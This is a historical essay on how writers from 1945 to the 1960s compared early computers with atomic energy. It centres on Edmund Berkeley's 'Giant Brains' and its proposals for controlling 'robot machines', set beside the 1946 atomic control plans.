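# Early post-war comparisons of thinking machines with atomic energy

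## Computers and atomic energy in public debate after 1945

Between 1945 and the mid-1960s, some writers on computing compared the first automatic computers with atomic energy, a term that then covered nuclear energy in both bombs and power plants. They argued that a machine able to do some of the work of thought could help or harm people on the same scale, and several asked whether governments should control it in a similar way. People commonly called such a machine a "thinking machine", while newspapers preferred "giant brain", "mechanical brain" or "electronic brain". The writers disagreed about whether a machine can do more than its instructions and whether anyone could separate its dangerous uses from its useful ones.

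Computers and atomic energy were both new to the public. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the US Army announced its first electronic computer in February 1946.

### The first large computers

Before the war a computer was usually a person. Groups of human computers worked out scientific and military tables on desk calculators, and the US Army depended on them for firing tables, which list the settings a crew needs to aim a new gun. The War Department (1946) explained in its press release announcing ENIAC that the Army had about 200 trained computers finishing these tables and had still worried that guns would pile up at the depots for lack of tables. According to the American Physical Society (APS), a person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a single 60-second trajectory. A differential analyser, a machine that represents the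 quantities in an equation with turning shafts, took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds.

Harvard already had a large automatic calculator, the Mark I, which Howard Aiken designed and IBM helped to build in 1944. Frank Leary's *Behind the Giant Brains* (Radio & Television News, 1957) describes how it calculated with relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes, and took its instructions from punched paper tape. ENIAC, short for Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, had no moving parts in its calculating circuits. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed it at the University of Pennsylvania with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in radios. An average radio of the time had ten. A second release of the same day, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), gave its weight as 30 tons and its power consumption as 150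 kilowatts.

ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second, since its internal clock gave 100,000 pulses a second and one addition took 20 of them. Multiplication of ten-digit numbers was slower, at about 360 a second. Several of the machine's 20 adding units could work at once, so the War Department could also advertise more than ten million additions in five minutes, roughly seven times what a single unit would manage. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978), a history of computing at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, put ENIAC at only about 500 operations a second, presumably because a real calculation mixes additions with slower steps.

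Setting up a problem on ENIAC took far longer than running it. A scientist had to write down the equations and break them into a sequence of operations such as addition and multiplication, and then people set switches and plugged in cables so that the units worked in the right order. ENIAC could also compare two numbers and follow one of two courses of calculation depending on the result. The War Department called this ability essential to any automatic computer, but stated just as firmly that the machine "cannot do creative thinking".

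### Fission, and ENIAC's first problem

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission. When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in an atomic nucleus, strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus, producing a chain reaction. If more than one of them does so on average, the number of fissions grows with every round. The reaction sustains itself only above a critical size, because in a smaller lump of material too many neutrons escape through the surface.

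In a reactor, engineers hold the chain reaction steady with rods that absorb surplus neutrons, and draw off the heat. In a bomb, they assemble or compress the material in an instant and let the reaction run. The physics is the same and the fuels overlap, so any scheme for controlling the bomb had to cover power plants too.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was short of calculating capacity from the start. By 1944 its 25-person desk-calculator group was the largest in the Theoretical Division, and its punched-card machines at first took about three months to solve a single problem, according to Lazarus and colleagues. Machines outside the laboratory also helped. In *You're Not Very Smart After All* (The Saturday Evening Post, 1950), John Kobler described how the Mark I group at Harvard received an Army problem that seemed to make no sense. The figures apparently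 described an immense output of energy from a tiny input of matter. The group realised only after Hiroshima that it had been doing the mathematics of the atomic bomb.

ENIAC was finished after the war ended, and Los Alamos used it before the Army's gunners did. Fitzpatrick's *Teller's Technical Nemeses* identifies the machine's first calculation as the "Super problem", the first attempt to calculate whether a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb was feasible. *From Mars to Minerva*, in Physics Today, gives the same account, and the laboratory's historians call the run the first significant thermonuclear calculation.

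A hydrogen bomb fuses light nuclei, whereas a fission bomb splits heavy ones. Fusion requires heating the fuel to a critical temperature, which for pure deuterium (heavy hydrogen) is hundreds of millions of degrees. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to supply the heat, but he and his group had found the calculations too hard to do by hand. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised both Los Alamos and the ENIAC project, arranged for Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel to run the problem on the ENIAC computer in 1945 and 1946. In an interview at the Nuclear Museum, Metropolis recalled von Neumann arguing that they should go first because their problem would test about 95% of ENIAC's control units, compared with about 25% for the Army's ballistics work.

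The run was a disappointment as physics. ENIAC's memory was so small that the team had to treat the bomb in one dimension and omit several effects, and the calculation did not settle whether the fuel would ignite. As late as May 1950, Teller complained to von Neumann of a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the Super. Fitzpatrick reports that he blamed this on the lack of fast computers.

The laboratory meanwhile borrowed whatever machines it could, including IBM's SSEC in New York in 1948 and the National Bureau of Standards' SEAC in 1951. Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, notes that computing machines also helped make up for the staff who left after the war. The laboratory finished its own computer, MANIAC, in 1952 and immediately used it on a different, more workable hydrogen-bomb design, which the United States tested that November.

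Computers were used in nuclear weapons work before the press began comparing them with atomic energy, though few readers in 1946 could have known it. The War Department told reporters that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained human computers 100 man-years, and that the machine had finished it in two weeks, two hours of which were electronic computing. The department did not name the customer or the subject, and it listed nuclear physics among the machine's peacetime uses.

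### Atomic energy as threat and promise

President Truman set the pattern for talk about atomic energy in his statement on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. He threatened Japan with more atomic bombs, but also said that atomic energy might one day supplement the power from coal, oil and falling water, though only after long research. Popular writers dropped this qualification. David Dietz, a newspaper science editor, promised readers in 1945 that they would drive for a year on a pellet of atomic fuel the size of a vitamin pill. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, argued within two weeks of Hiroshima that the bomb had made the nation-state obsolete and that people would have to choose between world government and destruction.

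Congress legislated for both prospects at once. The Army had run the wartime bomb project, and an early bill would have left military officers with a strong hand in its successor. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against that bill. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created instead a commission of five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission, and this body took over the Army's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. The Act declared that atomic energy should serve public welfare and a higher standard of living, subject always to the needs of defence. It reserved to the government the ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that made it, and it brought in a special category of secret, "restricted data", with penalties up to death for the worst breaches. (Plans of the same year for an international authority over dangerous atomic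 work came to nothing.)

Civilian control did not mean peaceful use. Los Alamos became one of the commission's laboratories and went on designing bombs.

Nobody proposed a comparable law for computers in 1946, and official policy encouraged industry to use and produce them. The War Department advertised ENIAC to manufacturers of jet engines and electron tubes, and predicted that later machines would cost much less than the $400,000 it had spent on this one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had a legal monopoly of fissionable material, had an overt policy of encouraging companies to produce digital computers commercially, according to Lazarus and colleagues. It did so because its weapons laboratory needed them.

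### The "electronic brain" in the newspapers

In Britain the phrase "electronic brain" took hold in the autumn of 1946. On 31 October Admiral Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South-East Asia, addressed the anniversary dinner of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, of which he was president. The institution's *The 21st Anniversary Dinner* (1946) records the event, and the fullest newspaper account is the Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946). Mountbatten said that an electronic brain would enormously extend the scope of the human brain, with radio valves activating one another as brain cells do. He cited ENIAC, which could solve in four seconds a trajectory problem that took a mathematician about ten days. He said designers were now working on machines to exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment".

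According to the speech, one of the machines could play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Within days, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in New Zealand's Press, reported that a machine could play chess but omitted that it would play badly.

Neither newspaper reports Mountbatten mentioning atomic energy. They report that he closed with an appeal, saying that the world faced a revolution of the mind and that scientists had been too inclined to sit in ivory towers and wash their hands of the results of their discoveries. According to the Press, he compared this attitude to Pontius Pilate's and called it anti-social. His audience would have known that the atomic bomb had made the responsibility of scientists a subject for after-dinner speeches, but this is an inference from the appeal's tone and its date, in the months after Hiroshima.

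Newspapers were calling computers "brains" before the machines were finished. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, traces the British habit to that same autumn, when the government's National Physical Laboratory announced a computer called the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. *Machine with a Memory*, a report that drew on the London *Evening News*, described it as Britain's £125,000 "electronic brain", expected in two years. The laboratory had a pilot version running in 1950 and completed the machine late in 1951. In October 1947 the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mechanical Brain* (1947) reported that Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge had completed his computer, EDSAC, which did not work until May 1949.

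Another report of 1947, which survives in the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, rated the Cambridge machine 25 times smarter than the best American one. This figure compared only storage, since EDSAC was to hold 500 numbers and ENIAC held 20. Wilkes fed some of the excitement by telling the reporter that the machine might make discoveries in atomic physics and might even solve philosophical problems too difficult for people. Other builders, notably Aiken at Harvard and the mathematician Douglas Hartree at Cambridge, hated the word "brain".

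### Feedback, cybernetics and automation

Mountbatten's electronic brain would do more than calculate quickly. It would receive information about the machinery it controlled and use it to keep the machinery following people's instructions. Engineers call this feedback, which means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. A household thermostat is a simple example, and Radio & Television News used it to persuade readers that computers were no more monstrous than a heating system. The owner sets a temperature on a dial, and a metal thermometer measures the temperature of the room. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room falls below the setting and off when it has warmed up.

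Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made feedback the centre of a new subject. During the war he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at the point where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived, which meant predicting the pilot's behaviour as well as the plane's path. He came to think that the same mathematics applied to both nerves and circuits. He named the subject cybernetics, from a Greek word for steersman, and defined it as the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine. On this view, a computer belongs to the same family as thermostats, gun directors and nervous systems.

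Automation is production or office work in which machines do the job and also control themselves. Kobler described the idea to readers of The Saturday Evening Post without using the word. He reported that a calculator fitted with pressure valves and strain gauges could run an entire factory. Remote hydroelectric plants already regulated their own water levels and signalled when they were in danger. Automation matters to the comparison with atomic energy because a machine with feedback, valves and motors acts on the world directly, while a machine that only prints numbers can harm people only through someone who acts on the numbers.

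### Two top targets of research

Kobler's article appeared on 18 February 1950, less than three weeks after Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the previous August. Kobler opened by writing that the computers coming out of laboratories "from New York to Moscow" had more power for good or evil than supersonic flight and nuclear fission. He added that *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party, had recently named atomic energy and computing machinery as the country's two top priorities for scientific research.

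Kobler gave no date for the announcement and quoted none of it. The passage is therefore good evidence of what a mass American readership heard about Soviet priorities but much weaker evidence of the priorities themselves. In 1946 the newspapers had presented the computer as a marvel with some serious responsibilities. Four years later Kobler placed it beside the bomb as an object of rivalry between states. As an example, he reported that IBM's mathematicians were baffled by a calculation they called "Problem Hippo", whose statement filled 36 pages and which would need nine million operations and 150 hours on the SSEC. They did not know its purpose, but they knew it had been sent from the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, an address Kobler printed.

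By January 1957 the comparison was common enough to appear in a magazine about radio and television sets. Leary wrote in Radio & Television News that "more considered opinions" ranked the computer equal with atomic energy and held that the war had produced no technical advance more important than these two. He did not say whose opinions these were. The claim is milder than Kobler's because it ranks the two by importance and does not mention good and evil. Leary credited the American computing writer Edmund Berkeley with the phrase "giant brains", which Leary thought much abused.

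## Edmund Berkeley on what thinking machines promise and threaten

In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, whose title includes the phrase Leary thought much abused, Berkeley (1949) described four large calculators completed between 1942 and 1946, including ENIAC and Harvard's Mark I. He then gave one chapter to what such machines might do for people and another to how society might control them. He meant the book for everyone, and reported that, apart from words he had defined, its explanations used fewer than 1,800 different words of two or more syllables.

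According to the IEEE Computer Society's short biography *Edmund C. Berkeley*, the book was the first widely accepted popular work on computers and attached the name "brain" to them. Newspapers had already been using the word for three years, so Berkeley probably established a usage that others had started. Aiken, whom Berkeley thanked first in his acknowledgements, disliked the word.

### An actuary among computers

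Berkeley, a New Yorker born in 1909, took a mathematics degree at Harvard in 1930. Longo (2013), in *On the Procrustean Bed*, quotes his complaint that he had wanted to be a creative mathematician but his parents had urged him into a safe job. He became an actuary and worked for Prudential in New Jersey from 1934. The Navy called him up in 1942. According to *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, in Communications of the ACM, he reached Aiken's laboratory at Harvard only in August 1945, the month Hiroshima was bombed, and left the following April.

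Back at Prudential, Berkeley investigated whether an electronic machine could take over the company's paperwork. He estimated that it would save 230,000 hours of labour a year on the monthly premium bills alone, worth about $250,000 before the cost of the machine. In 1947 he circulated the notice that led to the Association for Computing Machinery, the first professional society for computing, and he became its first secretary. He had been planning a book on "Giant Brains" since the end of 1946 and hoped to sell 50,000 copies.

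He resigned from Prudential in July 1948, and accounts of his reasons differ. Communications of the ACM attributes the resignation to a new vice-president who had little sympathy for the computer work, and Longo quotes a recollection of Berkeley's that also blames a change of vice-presidents. SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, an entry in a directory of archives, and the guide to the Computer History Museum's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers* give a different reason. In their account, Prudential had assigned him to identify the greatest hazards of modern life, and he had concluded that the greatest was nuclear war. He quit because the company dropped the project and forbade him to pursue it even in his own time.

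Both could be true. The first reason has the better support, since it rests partly on Berkeley's memos of that summer. But if the second is also right, he already thought nuclear war the gravest danger of all when he compared computers with atomic energy, and he was not looking for a dramatic image to sell a book. (He later campaigned for nuclear disarmament.)

### What Berkeley meant by thinking

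Berkeley opened by asking whether machines can think. He proposed to describe the kind of behaviour that people already call thinking, and then see whether a machine could do it. He did not try to compare a machine with the inside of a brain, because nobody knew how a brain adds 2 and 3.

One of Berkeley's examples is a traveller who comes to a fork in the road, reads the signpost, compares it with the place he wants to reach, and turns left or right. Anyone would agree that he is thinking. A calculator that Bell Laboratories had built for the Army could check whether a number that came up in the middle of a calculation was larger or smaller than 3, then continue with a different process in each case. Berkeley regarded this as the same operation, a logical choice, and concluded that the machine was thinking too.

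The War Department had described the same ability in ENIAC three years earlier but had insisted that the machine could not think creatively. The department and Berkeley agreed about what the machines did but differed over how much the word "thinking" should cover. Berkeley defined it broadly, as "computing, reasoning, and other handling of information". He used "information" to mean marks that have meaning, and "handling" to mean changing some marks into others in ways that have meaning.

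Even an ordinary office adding machine meets this first definition, and Berkeley used one as an example. He therefore needed a second definition for the machines in his title. He defined a mechanical brain as a machine that also moves information from one of its parts to another without human help and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Someone writes out the whole program, puts it into the machine and presses a button. Berkeley wrote that machines that handle information were more than 2,000 years old, but that these two properties were new.

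He also wrote that no mechanical brain could yet think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all of its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complicated situation outside itself, though a fox could do all of these. Berkeley saw good reason to believe that machines would eventually do most of them, if not all. He gave little weight to the objection that some work needs judgement, since he thought a judgement was usually just a rule whose factors are hard to express. Once someone had put the factors into words, and the words into machine language, a machine could follow the rule too.

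By Berkeley's definition, a machine that turns marks into other marks can think without having any purposes, so someone else has to supply them. He came back to the household thermostat three times to explain how. The owner decides what "warm" means and sets the dial. In the same way, a factory manager decides what counts as the "best" order of production and sets the machine to find it. Berkeley's account of the dangers depends on this view, because if people supply all the purposes, the danger also comes from people.

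### What the machines would do for people

Berkeley most wanted thinking machines to help people use the knowledge they already had. Libraries held more than anyone could read, and technical journals were too condensed for most people to understand. He compared the problem with the history of armour. Soldiers gave up armour when gunpowder made it too heavy to carry, and it came back in 1917 with a motor, as the tank. Printing had likewise produced more recorded information than one head could hold, and he saw the automatic calculator, which arrived in 1944, as a brain with a motor.

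Berkeley's fullest example is the automatic library, which he describes in three stages. In the first, a reader who wants to make biscuits dials the subject into a catalogue machine, which shows the titles of three or four suitable books on a screen. In the second, the machine holds the pages of all the books and produces a copy of the recipe. In the third, the library supplies a magnetic tape that controls an automatic cooker in the reader's kitchen, which makes the biscuits.

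Other machines in the chapter depend on recognising patterns. An "automatic typist" would read print and eventually handwriting, using phototubes each aimed at one small square of the paper. Berkeley drew a grid of 15 squares to show how the machine could tell an A from an H by checking whether the middle square of the top row is black. An "automatic stenographer" would take dictation by matching sounds against about 40 stored units of English speech. The most general version, the "automatic recognizer", might translate foreign speech or work out the rules of a lost language such as Etruscan.

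Berkeley expected the most important use of thinking machines to be controlling other machines. His examples were tractors that plough a field without a driver, aeroplanes that fly and land themselves, and factories in which machines do the work and direct it.

In science, Berkeley borrowed a 1945 proposal by Vladimir Zworykin of the Radio Corporation of America. A thousand weather stations would send their observations to a central "weather brain" at eight in the morning, and every newspaper and airport would have the forecast by 8:50. Later the machine would also be used to work out where to intervene in the weather. Pilots had recently dropped a few pounds of dry ice into clouds and apparently brought down several hundred tons of rain or snow, so Berkeley thought even hurricanes might one day be steered to some extent.

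A "psychological trainer" would treat neurosis by showing a patient films and questions and choosing the next ones based on the patient's answers. It would follow a program written by a physician. Berkeley suggested that patients might be franker with a machine, especially if they could look over the record before deciding whether to show it to the doctor.

In economics, large models would let people calculate how a rise in the price of steel affects farming, or how much industry must pay in wages for consumers to buy back what it produces. Berkeley had long been interested in the question about wages. Communications of the ACM describes him as a young graduate in the New Deal years who hoped mathematicians would find out why industrial capitalism produced too much yet left people short.

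The IEEE Computer Society's biography calls Berkeley's view of what computers could do, or soon would do, "somewhat optimistic". He thought that within a few years machines would probably store information about what was in libraries and help people find it. He put the contents of the Library of Congress at about 100 trillion binary digits, or yes-or-no units of information. The Harvard machine could store 132 numbers of 23 digits, or about 12,000 units at his rate of four to a digit. A catalogue needs far less room than the books, and he was counting on magnetic tape, but the gap was still enormous. His prediction of an automatic typist was better supported, since inventors had already taken out many patents for one.

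Berkeley's chapter on benefits also mentions some of the harms. He listed missiles, which could carry either bombs or mail, among the uses of automatic control. He wrote that the automatic factory filled people "with concern as well as with amazement", but put off the reasons until the next chapter.

### Frankenstein's monster and Rossum's robots

The last chapter opens with the objection that a machine that only thinks seems to need no control, because it produces only information, and information is just an arrangement of marks. Berkeley accepted the premise but thought the conclusion avoided the issue, since people build mechanical brains only to use their output. A guided missile, for example, carries one only to hit its target. He therefore considered the thinking machine together with the machinery that acts on its results, and called the combination a "robot machine".

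Berkeley took his precedents from fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a young Swiss student makes a powerful living creature and abandons it because it is ugly. People attack the creature wherever it goes, and it becomes bitter. It asks its maker for a mate, and he agrees. When he breaks his promise, it kills his family and friends. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in Prague in 1921, a factory mass-produces artificial workers called robots. Its manager, Domin, promises that they will abolish poverty and leave people free to perfect themselves. Ten years later, the makers have given some robots more human traits, including the ability to feel pain, and these robots lead the others in a revolt that kills every human except one architect.

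Berkeley called the two works warnings and separated what he considered fact in them from fancy. He thought machines of flesh and nerves were unlikely to appear soon, but machines made of wheels, wires and tubes already existed and were stronger and faster than people. He doubted that such machines would become dangerous of their own "free will" and believed the danger would come when "antisocial human beings" got hold of the controls.

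This changes both stories considerably. Shelley's creature and Čapek's robots do harm because they have grievances, and a machine that fits Berkeley's definition of thinking has none. The stories still illustrate the general point that inventors can fail to foresee what they are releasing. Berkeley also found hope in them. He quoted the monster's offer to do its duty to mankind if its maker does his, and Domin's promise of a world without poverty, and said that both were right about what was possible.

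### Weapons

Berkeley named physical danger and unemployment as the two chief harms to expect from robot machines. His discussion of physical danger was mostly about weapons. He said that some existing weapons could, in the wrong hands, kill most people on earth "in a day or two", and that mechanical brains were closely related to at least two kinds of them. Scientists had used the machines to solve problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles. Automatic devices for aiming guns had also helped to win the last war, and he expected them to matter more in the next.

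In 1946 the War Department withheld the name of ENIAC's first customer. Three years later Berkeley could write about the connection between computers and atomic weapons in a book for the general public, with a note that to the best of his knowledge nothing in it was secret.

Berkeley's estimate of the killing power was too high for 1949. He put the Hiroshima dead at 70,000. At that rate, killing half of the world's roughly 2.5 billion people would have taken about 18,000 bombs, far more than any country had. He may also have been counting bacterial weapons, since he mentions them later in the chapter, but he gave no figures for them.

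He then considered whether people could escape the danger. They could not go back to a simpler life, as Victor Frankenstein had wished, because the flow of technical knowledge would not stop. They could not move somewhere safe, since an aeroplane flying at 300 miles an hour could reach any place on earth within 48 hours. And they could not rely on luck, because most kinds of animal in the fossil record had died out, and the best efforts of scientists had not saved the American chestnut from a fungus.

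Berkeley ultimately traced the physical danger to prejudice, which he considered an infectious disease of the mind. He argued that people who lack something they deeply need become resentful, and if they cannot express the resentment reasonably, they look for someone else to hurt. Scientific education did not protect against this, because between 1933 and 1939 Germany, one of the most scientific countries in the world, had become one of the most prejudiced. Hatred was not new, but it could now do far more damage. A man who ran amok with a sword or a pistol could do only limited harm, whereas a single weapon, used once, had destroyed much of a city.

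This is the book's most careful account of the danger, but the weapon it describes is the atomic bomb. Berkeley gave no comparable example of a robot machine multiplying the harm that one hateful person could do. The guided missile, which needs no pilot willing to fly it, was a possible example, but he did not develop the point.

### Unemployment

The second threat was to people's livelihoods. Berkeley illustrated it with a clipping from the February 1947 issue of *Modern Industry*, which called a vending machine for books a "robot salesman". The machine held 96 books in 15 titles and took quarters. Berkeley knew this was a modest beginning, but he asked his readers whether they could feel the robot's breath on the backs of their necks.

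Berkeley's serious argument about unemployment concerns automatic factories. He thought a few might run with one watchman, like a hydroelectric station, while most factories, farms and mines would still need workers, but far fewer. He thought this would cause considerably more unemployment than earlier machines had, though he did not claim it would be a new kind.

Berkeley wrote that an employee would ask what to do when a machine made years of acquired skill worthless, and a businessman would ask how to sell his products if half of his customers had lost their jobs. Norbert Wiener had raised the employee's worry in *Cybernetics* the year before. Berkeley had also seen the problem from the employer's side at Prudential, where he had hoped to save 230,000 hours of work, or about what 115 clerks worked in a year.

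The businessman's question is the more interesting one, because figures Berkeley gave elsewhere in the chapter bear on it. Between 1939 and 1943, the number of people in work in the United States rose from 45 million to 52.5 million, and the index of industrial production rose from 109 to 239. Berkeley used these numbers to show that a vast increase in production was possible, and that the difficulty would be sharing it out fairly. They also show that production more than doubled while employment rose by a sixth. The comparison is rough, since the employment figures seem to cover all workers and the production index covers only industry. But it suggests that a leap in output need not destroy jobs as long as someone buys the goods. In 1943 the buyer was a government at war, and Berkeley did not say who it would be in peacetime.

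Chapter 12 leaves out some harms that the machines in chapter 11 might cause. The psychological trainer would record a patient's answers and perhaps his bodily tension, but Berkeley did not discuss what an employer or a policeman might do with the record. He also did not treat dependence on the machines as a danger. Earlier in the book he had even proposed "Don't think; let the machine do it for you" as a motto for the room that houses a mechanical brain.

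### The comparison with atomic energy

Atomic energy first appears in the preface, where Berkeley ranked the new machines with its release as "one of the great achievements of the present century". This is a claim about importance and contains no warning. The more important comparison comes near the start of the last chapter, where he explained that the book had so far stressed benefits and would now stress harm. He wrote that both were real possibilities and that people's actions would bring about one or the other. He then drew the parallel: "atomic energy is a great possibility for benefit and for harm". The next sentence begins, "It is the nature of control to put a fence around danger".

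In the passage, both technologies can do great good or great harm, and people decide which. The remark about the fence applies to any danger, and Berkeley used it to explain why a chapter on control has to dwell on the worst cases.

Berkeley left out most of what made atomic energy unusual. An atomic bomb needs fissionable material, which by law only the government could own, whereas a mechanical brain can be built with ordinary radio tubes or with relays, which Berkeley said cost five to ten dollars each. He had designed a very small mechanical brain, Simon, as a teaching model and described it in chapter 3. According to SNAC, a mechanic and two Columbia University students finished building it in April 1950. Berkeley also mentioned nothing in computing that resembles critical size. Unemployment, one of his two chief dangers, has no counterpart on the atomic side of the comparison.

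Berkeley never compared the harm that computers could do with the harm that bombs could do, so the passage does not argue that the two are equal in magnitude, although the word "great" and the preface might suggest it. Whenever he wrote about mass death in the rest of the chapter, he attributed the killing to atomic and bacterial weapons, which mechanical brains helped to design or steer. He did propose a single public body to deal with atomic energy, bacterial defence, mental health and robot machines, but the inclusion of mental health shows that he was not ranking the items by how many people they could kill.

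Berkeley wanted some control over both robot machines and atomic energy, but he did not argue that they needed it equally. He thought private ownership with public regulation would be enough for many kinds of robot machine, whereas he described atomic energy as entirely under public control and thought the reason was obvious.

The remaining reading, equal ambiguity, is the one the passage supports. Berkeley held that computers, like atomic energy, can serve opposite ends, and that people choose which. This is a much smaller claim than Kobler's, which put computers above nuclear fission and appeared in February 1950, the month of the book's second printing. It is also easier to defend, but its weakness is that it would fit many other inventions. Berkeley's own example of a missile that delivers either bombs or letters would have made the point without mentioning the atom.

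## Control as a fence around danger, and the atomic model for it

Several pages before he proposed any controls, Berkeley wrote that it is the nature of control "to put a fence around danger." He didn't credit the phrase to anyone, so it is probably his own. He added that readers who found a chapter on social control out of place in a scientific book should skip it.

His proposals concern ownership, regulation and inspection. Although he does not use the word "fence" again in them, they fit the image because most of them mark off a class of machines or activities as dangerous and name someone to guard it.

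### What Berkeley wanted to enclose

Berkeley divided the problem of control into an easy half and a hard half. The easy half was working out what society would arrange if people were reasonable and tolerant, and nearly all his detailed proposals concern this half.

Berkeley expected private ownership with public regulation for a great many kinds of robot machine, his term for a thinking machine joined to machinery that acts. The United States already governed its railroads, banks, airlines, telephone companies and life insurers this way, and Berkeley knew life insurance from his years at Prudential. The regulation was meant to ensure that the machines never threatened people's safety. He did not say what a regulator would look for in, for example, an automatic factory.

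He wanted stricter limits on guided missiles and the automatic aiming of guns. In the United States, the Department of Defense would keep all such work under close control. This might keep the machines away from the "antisocial human beings" he feared, but the department controlling the work would also be its chief customer.

Only the next part of the plan, an international agency, could have restrained the department itself. Berkeley proposed that the agency, perhaps an organ of the United Nations, inspect and control any robot machine activity worldwide that closely affected public safety. It would watch missiles, robot pilots for aeroplanes and automatic gunfire control. Berkeley thought the agency could identify the factories that made them because the work took so much skill. Its inspectors would also have to visit computing laboratories and examine the problems people were solving there,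 because a giant brain could help to design weapons of mass destruction. The agency would answer to a legislature or executive representing everyone in the world.

Unemployment needed a different kind of control, because the machine that put people out of work also produced the abundance. Berkeley therefore proposed regulating the machine's net profits rather than the machine itself. Part would go to those who had done most to devise it and part to society as a whole, under a rule he thought could be simpler than some existing taxes. The rule would take account of rewards for inventors, lower prices for consumers, money for research and "adequate assistance" for people who lost their jobs.

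He gave no figures for these shares and did not say how long the assistance would last. At the end of the chapter he set a higher standard, writing that people would be free from the threat of the robot machine only when they had an effective guarantee of physical safety and adequate employment. His plan does not meet that standard, because it would assist people without jobs but would not create jobs for them.

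Berkeley then called his own scheme "glaringly impractical", because most people are unreasonable most of the time. He saw three obstacles. Ignorance was the smallest, and he expected it to decline as people read more about the machines. Prejudice was far worse, and he thought the cure was to befriend the prejudiced person and draw out his hatreds with questions, without criticising him, until he saw through them. The third obstacle was a narrow point of view. A two-year-old grabs any toy he sees, and as he grows up his loyalties widen to include his family, neighbourhood and nation. They usually stop there, but an international agency needed people whose loyalties extended beyond their own nation.

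Berkeley thought no existing organisation had both the strength and the vision for the job. The United Nations might have some of the vision but lacked the power. He settled for asking individuals to take on extra responsibility, as they do in wartime, and for the combined public commission for atomic energy, bacterial defence, mental health and robot machines. The commission would study, educate, advise and exercise "some measure of control". This is much less than the world agency he described a few pages earlier.

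### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments had already tried to agree on a fence around atomic energy. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose safeguards. Most of the work was done by consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their plan appeared in March as the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Anyone building a fence must first establish that the problem has boundaries, and one chapter of the report is titled "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries".

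The consultants had an advantage over Berkeley, because every route to a bomb began with uranium or, to a lesser extent, thorium. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease these metals wherever they occurred in useful quantities, and would operate all the dangerous plants. Nations and their citizens could carry on safe activities under licence, with minimal inspection.

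Lilienthal's group had considered two simpler arrangements. In the first, nations would run their own plants under international inspection, but the group thought this would be complex and irritating, and would encourage suspicion and deceit. In the second, the authority would take over everything to do with atomic energy. The group expected this to cause milder versions of the same problems, and to disrupt industry so much that nations might never accept it. The plan therefore depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones.

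The sorting rule starts from the three main problems of making an atomic weapon: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making these into a bomb. An activity is dangerous if its plant, as it stands or after "subtle alterations", solves any one of the three. A uranium mine is therefore dangerous, even though nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. An activity is safe if, with only a little supervision, it cannot physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intend.

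An activity could count as safe if it used far less material than a bomb needs, or if the material had been denatured. Denaturing meant treating plutonium or uranium-235 so that it still worked in a reactor but would not make an effective explosive by any known method. Reversing the treatment required complex plant and considerable skill.

On these grounds the consultants classed radioactive tracers for medicine and research as safe, along with small research reactors. They also classed large power reactors that ran on denatured fuel as safe, though they called these more marginal and wanted supervision of their design, construction and operation. If a government seized the fuel from one such reactor, it might need two or three years to produce a few bombs. The consultants classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives as dangerous.

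The safe power reactors needed fuel that only the dangerous plants could make, and those plants would produce about as much power as the safe reactors. The international authority would therefore own about half of any large atomic power industry. The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", because someone might find a way to use denatured material in a bomb. They wrote that an authority that could not keep redrawing the line would deserve no confidence.

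Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan*, he called atomic energy a "dread power" that science could turn into a "giant help to humanity", but said that science could not show how to prevent its misuse. Berkeley wrote much the same three years later. Baruch added to the plan "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who broke the agreement. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders.

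Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, including one against itself. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister to his government, reproduces Baruch's demand that there be no veto for countries that violated their promises about atomic energy. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received Baruch's speech warmly, then criticised the veto clause among themselves as unrealistic.

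The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different proposal. In a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, Smith (1946) summarised it as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, together with the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had at the time.

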